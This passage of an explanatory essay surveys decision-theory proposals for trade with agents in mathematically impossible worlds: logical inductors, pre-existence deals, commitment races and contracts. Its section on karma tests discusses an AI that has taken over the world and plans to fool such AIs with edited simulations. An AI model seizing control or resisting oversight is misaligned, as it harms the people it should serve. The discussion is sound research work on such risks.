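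Omega could object that if the digit had been different, the inductor would have known the different digit and still refused. To reach this conclusion by altering the inductor, Omega has to find every trader that calculates the digit, as well as any that read it from the price of an obscure sentence where others have stored it. Appel compares this to asking what an agent would do if matrices had no singular-value decomposition, a standard way of factoring them, when the agent uses that decomposition to choose.

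A simplified example shows how the inductor could notice the alteration. Suppose that 100 equally wealthy traders all calculate that a binary digit is 1, and that Omega recognizes and alters 60 of them. The price of "the digit is 1" might fall from nearly $1 to around 40 cents. A digit that all the traders can calculate shouldn't have such a price, so the price is a sign of tampering. An agent that expects this can adopt a policy of paying only when it sees such a price.

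If Omega recognized all the traders instead, the price would fall almost to zero and look like the normal price of a false statement, so the altered copy would refuse. Two agents with the same policy can therefore get different rewards, which is why Appel calls the problem unfair.

Appel also thinks that an altered inductor is no longer a fair test of the original, because Omega has tampered with the prior that the agent uses to choose. If someone simulates a version of you that is convinced the moon is about to hit the Earth, you probably can't control what that version does.

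A commenter objected that Appel's inductor has an easier task than a logical mugging is meant to pose. Logical muggings are supposed to use questions that the agent can't answer in advance, and if a digit is so distant that no efficient method can compute it in time, the inductor can't predict it either. The objection limits Appel's argument to coins that the agent can already predict, but it doesn't make code surgery any fairer in those cases.

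Chris Leong's version avoids the surgery because Omega predicts how the agent responds to a report of the digit. In *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, Leong compares the mugging to Parfit's Hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver rescues a stranded traveler only if the driver predicts that the traveler will pay on reaching town. A driver who predicts perfectly never takes a traveler who wouldn't pay, so it is unclear what it means to ask what that traveler would do in town. But one can ask how the traveler would respond to an input that describes being in town. Omega likewise predicts the agent's response to an input, which is an ordinary fact that the agent determines by choosing its policy.

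In the commenter's example without copies, being an agent that pays raises Omega's estimate *p*, which exists whether the digit is even or odd. But if the digit is odd, Omega never uses the estimate to pay out. The agent has influenced something real, though Omega would pay the $10 that made this worthwhile only in the case that mathematics rules out.

In Dai's bargaining problem, no such computation even has to take place. The staples maximizer in the actual universe may be modelling the paperclip maximizer while it makes its request, and a willingness to hand over control would affect the model's result. But the staples maximizer has no control there, so it can't turn a favorable result into paperclips.

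### If the impossible partner itself matters

Someone who thinks the paperclip maximizer should keep the deal for its partner's sake has to defend this even if there is only one universe and one digit, nobody runs copies, and no other maximizers exist. The reader who proposed trading with reversed universes said this case confused them and offered no view on it.

One could defend the deal by saying that the paperclip maximizer values paperclips even in a world that can't exist. This is open to the same objection as caring about mathematical statements, which is that it confuses a description with the thing described. A participant in a later discussion added that, just as with an accurate description, someone may have to follow a contradictory one through many steps before finding the contradiction. But the contradictory one still doesn't describe a place where anything could be made.

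Another commenter's defense doesn't depend on valuing contradictions. Observing a fact doesn't prove that the observer's situation is possible, since each world looks real from the inside. On this view, the paperclip maximizer should allow that it may be the impossible one. If it is, it loses nothing real by handing over its universe, and the staples maximizer that would reciprocate controls the actual universe.

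This is the most consistent position for a defender of the deal, and it doesn't require simulations or other universes. But it works only if the paperclip maximizer keeps giving weight to the case where the digit is even after its calculator has shown an odd one. That weight comes from the logical prior the paperclip maximizer had, or would have had, before the calculation, not from anything in the actual universe. An agent that has updated on the result no longer uses that prior.

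## How could the parties know each other's wishes and agree on terms?

An agent that still gives weight to an impossible world after computing the digit of pi has a reason to keep its side of the bargain, but it also needs to know what the bargain requires. This is easy in Dai's problem because a staples maximizer appears and asks for staples, but a partner that would exist only if the digit were different can't ask for anything.

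Real agents who can't communicate already have trouble learning each other's wishes and agreeing on terms. Treutlein models their cooperation as a bargaining problem in which they are unsure of each other's values and situations but must all settle on the same compromise. An agent can narrow down what real strangers want by studying how minds evolve in the universe it can see, but it has no such evidence about minds in a world with different arithmetic.

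### Bargaining before anyone exists

One proposal avoids the guesswork by moving the negotiation to before anyone exists. Stuart Armstrong calls this a pre-existence deal, and *Acausal trade* describes it with a story about "waiting souls". Each set of aims has a disembodied representative. Before the universe begins, the representatives agree on one joint utility function, which every agent that comes to exist then maximises.

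The representatives have to decide how much each agent's aims count. If all counted equally, the aims of an agent with almost no chance of existing would count as much as those of an agent certain to exist, but would suddenly count for nothing if that chance fell to zero. Armstrong therefore prefers to weight each agent's utility by its probability of existing. If agent A exists with probability *p* and agent B with probability *q*, A should give up as much as *q*/*p* units of its own utility to produce one unit of B's, and B as much as *p*/*q* units to produce one of A's.

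A less generous scheme counts an agent's aims only if that agent exists. A then multiplies B's utility by the probability that B exists given that A does. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, the schemes give these limits:

| | Most that A gives up for one unit of B's utility | Most that B gives up for one unit of A's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone bargains before existing | 0.25 | 4 |
| Only existing agents count, and A and B exist independently | 0.2 | 0.8 |
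| Only existing agents count, and A and B can't both exist | 0 | 0 |

An agent that exists only if a particular digit is odd can't exist alongside one that exists only if that digit is even. So if only existing agents count, neither gives the other anything. They have a deal only if they are bound by what their representatives would have agreed to before the universe began.

Armstrong rejects pre-existence deals because no existing agent profits from one. An agent that expects to meet Omega can gain by changing how it makes decisions before the coin lands, but no agent can change anything before it exists. *Acausal trade* therefore says that insurance against never existing "always arrives too late". Armstrong imagines Omega telling someone that they had a 50 per cent chance of being born with radically different values that they find stupid. From the first moment of their life, they would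 lose something by serving those values and get nothing in return.

The same post applies this reasoning to mathematics. Omega asks for money because 17 × 19 = 323, and for a moment the agent isn't sure of the product. Armstrong thinks the agent should simply do the multiplication instead of using that moment to commit itself to paying. This is convincing for a calculation that takes a few seconds, but less so for the millionth digit of pi if the agent has to choose a policy long before it can compute the digit.

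Armstrong allows some exceptions. An existing agent might gain by joining if a large network of other agents enforced the deal, or if it suspected it was a simulation taking part in the negotiation. Someone who thinks all possible worlds are real and cares about them also has a reason to join, but Armstrong regards that as ordinary acausal trade. None of this helps a partner in a mathematically impossible world, because the enforcers would have to exist, the simulation would run on a real computer, and a person can believe in every possible world without believing in impossible ones.

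In summing up the series, Armstrong also asked how the agents could share a prior, and how much effort they must make to avoid dealing with logically impossible agents. A representative that has done no mathematics must allow for an agent that exists only if the millionth digit of pi is even. One that has computed a million digits would know the digit is odd and exclude that agent. The joint utility function therefore depends on how much mathematics the representatives do before they bargain, and agents who imagine the representatives stopping at different points will maximise different functions.

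### Karma tests

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes that real people stand in for the impossible partner. The aim is to persuade a superintelligent AI that has taken over the world to spare humans, even though it does not care about them.

The people would run simulated worlds in which mathematics appears to be different. They couldn't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they could edit the simulated minds so they never think about certain parts of mathematics and accept invented ones instead. They would also edit what the minds observe so that predictions based on the invented mathematics come true. If a mind noticed a contradiction, the people could rewind it and try again.

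The edits would target what the proposer calls "Kingmaker Logic", the mathematical facts that determine which kind of agent rules the universe. In one example, the rulers are old women who have mastered magic and believe they have a proof that magic must exist. The simulators watch how the women treat the weak, and substitute an actor for anyone the women torture. After a few years, the simulators bring the rulers out of the simulation and tell them the truth. Merciful rulers receive control of many more resources in the real world, while cruel ones live there as ordinary citizens. The simulators are never harsh, because someone may be testing them too.

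A real AI that knew of such plans couldn't rule out that it was in a test, even if its mathematics seemed to prove that nobody could challenge it. The proposer hopes that it would then devote one billionth of its universe to weaker agents, or ten trillion of the 10^22 stars that the proposer thinks lie within Earth's future reach. If the reward for passing were another universe's worth of paperclips, a paperclip maximizer would gain from doing so if its chance of being in a test was above about one in a billion.

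The plan has the same structure as the swap in Dai's problem. If it is easy to build an AI that shares human aims, humans end up in control and reward simulated AIs that showed mercy. If it is hard, AIs end up in control and spare some humans. Someone who doesn't yet know how hard it is can see that both sides would gain.

One commenter doubted that the plan would give an AI much evidence, because a few humans' intentions show little about how common such tests are, and a civilization that never had trouble with AI would have no reason to run them. The commenter added that the simulators would have to deceive every part of a superintelligence's thinking. The proposer replied that a remote possibility is enough, and that any civilization in which one side fears losing everything has a motive to run tests. The proposer also said that the subjects could be less intelligent than humans, and that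 humans could delay the tests until they have a friendly superintelligence to run them.

A harder problem is how the AI could know whom to please. Matolcsi raised it in the discussion of karma tests, having earlier proposed a less exotic deal between nearby branches of a quantum universe where humans or AIs prevailed (*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, 2024). Matolcsi asked why the AI should assume that its testers care about humans. They might care about octopuses, or be crystal people who want nobody to break rocks. "Agent" may be a natural concept in our mathematics, but an AI that suspects someone of distorting its logic can't rely on that. It also can't tell why it should protect existing agents instead of creating new ones.

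The proposer suggested being kind to all weaker agents, since there are enough stars for all of them. Some of them might want humans to suffer, but the proposer thought evolution was unlikely to produce many such minds. Matolcsi replied that there is enough room for humans and mosquitoes, but not for everything that a looser definition would count as an agent, or for every possible agent. Beings in a world with different logic also may not have evolved, so nobody can say what fraction of them enjoys torture.

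Matolcsi granted that "be kind to existing agents" is a fairly short instruction, so it might be among the AI's first guesses. Ordinary probability theory gives some support for favoring short instructions, because there are infinitely many possible instructions and their probabilities add up to 1, so sufficiently long ones must each get very little. But Matolcsi doubted that the AI could trust even this argument, since in a world where mathematics works differently, longer statements might get more probability than shorter ones and the total might still be 1.

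In a later reply, the proposer suggested changing only an AI's chance of a successful takeover in the simulations, and rewarding the AI directly for sparing humans. Matolcsi thought this might work but wasn't sure that one could talk about "humans" where logic is different. This seems the best version, because an AI can guess what the testers want if their world differs from its own in only one fact. The proposer also conceded that an AI probably can't imagine some alternatives, such as 2 + 2 = 5, because it would use ordinary addition to work out the consequences. Matolcsi concluded that trade across different mathematics was worth trying eventually, but that there was a decent chance it basically wouldn't work.

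### Starting with nearby branches

Matolcsi's objection to karma tests was partly that they start with the hardest trades. An agent should begin with a small group of partners that most of its members would pick out without consulting one another, and widen it step by step:

1. The winners of the race to build powerful AI, whether humans or AIs, make a deal across the quantum branches that have split since ChatGPT came out.
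2. Once they have learned to live together, they extend the deal to branches that split earlier in history.
3. They then include worlds where other empirical facts are different.
4. Finally, they try to include worlds where mathematics is different.

Matolcsi took much of this view from a conversation with Richard Ngo. The early partners share most of their history, so each has a good idea of what the others want. Later trades bring in stranger minds, and the members find it harder to agree on which group to trade with next. The person who proposed karma tests accepted that a superintelligence might follow this order, but saw no reason for humans to put off discussing the last step.

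This order helps more with the problem of unknown wishes than with the problem of timing. A coalition that has spent ages making deals with its neighbours will have done a great deal of mathematics before the fourth step. By then it may know every fact that a deal with an impossible world would have depended on, including how hard it was to build a safe AI.

### When one side works out the answer first

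Two agents can find terms that suit both only while neither is nearly certain of the digit, and one agent's calculation can be enough to end the deal. Suppose odd and even are equally likely, and each universe can produce one unit for the agent that controls it or two units for the other. The paperclip maximizer has secretly computed the digit, and the staples maximizer hasn't. The paperclip maximizer agrees to swap if the digit is even, because it then controls nothing, but keeps its universe if the digit is odd.

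The staples maximizer would therefore give up its universe when it has one and get nothing when it doesn't. It expects half a unit if it refuses and nothing if it agrees, so it should refuse, even though it still doesn't know the digit. If it assigns probability *k* to its partner having done the calculation, it expects 1 − *k* units from agreeing, so it should agree only if *k* is below one half. With Dai's prizes, it should agree unless it is almost certain that its partner knows the digit.

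Updateless agents could avoid this problem by sticking to policies they chose in ignorance. But each would have to choose its policy based on its own prior, before learning how the other would choose.

### Races to commit

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argued in 2024 that this choice can go badly wrong. In the example above, before the agents know the digit, each expects one unit from a full swap and 0.5 units without a deal. Suppose that either agent can instead insist on a hard bargain, in which it receives all of the other's universe but gives only 60 per cent of its own. An agent that accepts these terms expects 0.6 units, which is still better than having no deal. The table gives the paperclip maximizer's expectation first.

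| | Staples maximizer is flexible | Staples maximizer insists |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer is flexible | 1 and 1 | 0.6 and 1.2 |
| Paperclip maximizer insists | 1.2 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

This bargaining problem is a version of Chicken, the game Soto used, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way. A player who waits to see what the other does can avoid the worst result but encourages the other to stand firm. Thinking about the other's likely strategy has the same effect as watching it. An agent that realizes this may stop thinking and commit at once. If each agent believes the other will probably give way, both commit to demanding terms and lose the deal.

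Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn freely. But the past self still has to use a prior that may be foolish to decide which information should affect the agent's actions. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to coordinate.

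Another reader suggested standing up to bullies just often enough to make bullying unprofitable. In the table, if the staples maximizer turns down a hard bargain 30 per cent of the time, the paperclip maximizer expects 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.99 units from insisting, slightly less than from a full swap. The staples maximizer loses only 0.03 units by refusing this often. Soto replied that the other side might have its own idea of fairness and punish departures from it. The policy also works only if the paperclip maximizer foresees the refusals, and it can't observe how the staples maximizer bargains because the staples maximizer's world doesn't exist.

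A third reader proposed that agents update on everything they compute and ignore only what they observe. Thinking would then never put an agent at a disadvantage, so it would have no reason to rush into commitments. The reader accepted that such an agent would do badly in logical counterfactual muggings, but thought these were unlikely to be common. Soto objected that similar situations may arise whenever agents bargain, and that some agents may be unwilling to give up the advantages of ignoring mathematics.

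Superintelligent agents may not be able to overcome these problems. Soto pointed out that improving at Go makes it easier to beat a human, but not a copy of oneself. More intelligent agents are better at cooperating, but also at gaining an edge over one another. Soto thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences would all be able to reason from roughly the same position of ignorance, as acausal trade among them would require.

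### A contract that neither side has worked out

Vladimir Nesov suggests that agents defer to a contract simpler than any of them. In 2026 Nesov described a contract as a computation that several agents allow to influence what they do. Each agent chooses its contracts according to its values, and commits to following them before it knows what they will require. The agents only need to understand the contract, not model one another in detail. In Dai's problem, a contract might be a short program that takes descriptions of the two universes and works out how much of each should go to paperclips.

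A version for digits of pi involves three agents. O knows that the 100th digit is odd, E knows that it is even, and U doesn't know. O has no reason to consider E, which can't exist. But U has a reason to consider E, and O has a reason to consider U, so O takes E's position into account as U understands it. The connection between O and U is the weakest part of this argument. If U is O's earlier self, before the calculation, then E's wishes affect what O does only if O still defers to that earlier self.

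A critic asked how anyone could tell that a huge and messy counterpart would follow the contract instead of laughing at those who did. Acausal partners can't check on each other the way parties who meet repeatedly can. Nesov replied that an agent's job is only to follow the contract, and that the contract should account for which kinds of agents are likely to follow it. The critic found this too abstract to apply to a particular case. Another sceptic thought contracts might help agents that are already fairly nice start cooperating, but wouldn't prevent coordination failures in general.

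Nesov's case for contracts relies on a computation having the same result wherever anyone runs it, just as 23 + 17 is 40 no matter who does the sum. This works for partners in distant galaxies, but not for partners whose mathematics differs. If the contract's result depended on the disputed digit, even indirectly, the paperclip maximizer and the staples maximizer would compute different terms. They would need a contract that doesn't depend on the digit, and to find one they would have to know which other mathematical facts would change with the digit.

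### Too much ignorance or too little

In the discussion of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski warned against both giving up control to beings that we don't think exist and missing real cooperation. The first mistake looks worse if the deal is all or nothing. The paperclip maximizer then loses its whole universe, and if it has misjudged what its partner wants or would do in return, it gets nothing even in the impossible world.

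An agent can limit that loss by offering only a small share. With Dai's prizes, if each side would hand over just a billionth of its universe, each would still expect about eleven times as much as without a deal. At more ordinary stakes, where the larger prize is, say, twice the smaller, handing over a billionth raises each side's expectation by only a billionth.

Missing real cooperation is harder to guard against. An AI that uses every mathematical fact it can compute to avoid deals with impossible beings may also lose deals with real ones. What a real partner will do is itself a mathematical fact, because it follows from the partner's program and situation. If the AI computes this before choosing its own policy, it may find that it no longer has a reason to do its part, and a partner that foresees this will not do its part either.

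A blanket rule against ignoring mathematics excludes some real partners along with the impossible ones. Most people would probably treat a partner's choice differently from a digit of pi, but nobody has turned that intuition into a rule an AI could use.

### Merging aims before more is known

In Dai's example, two people building an AI together each know that the other exists, and they can discuss their wishes and sign a contract. But they still have to decide whether to combine their aims into a weighted average now or bargain later, when they know more.

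Suppose the AI's resources can produce three units of what one person wants or one unit of what the other wants, and whose aims are easier to serve depends on a fact they haven't worked out. If they merge their aims now with equal weights, the AI will spend everything on the easier aim. If they wait and then have the AI maximise the product of their gains, it will split the resources equally. The table shows what the first and second person can expect.

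| | Even chance that the first person's aims are easier | 90 per cent chance that they are |
|---|---|---|
| Merge now with equal weights | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.7 and 0.3 |
| Bargain later | 1 and 1 | 1.4 and 0.6 |

Merging now is better for both if they are right that the odds are even. If the odds in fact favor the first person, the second would have done better to wait. So the choice depends on how much they trust their current estimate of the odds.

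A reader of Dai's problem applied the same question to one person with conflicting aims. The person should merge the aims into a weighted average if they have no uncertainty about mathematics, but otherwise they might do better to keep the aims separate until they know more. The reply was that keeping them separate is the safe choice anyway, because nobody should discard information before understanding whether it matters if they can keep it with little loss. The loss isn't always small, though. In the table, two people who wait when the odds are even each give up a third of what they could have expected, and someone who keeps dividing their effort between two aims may lose a similar amount.
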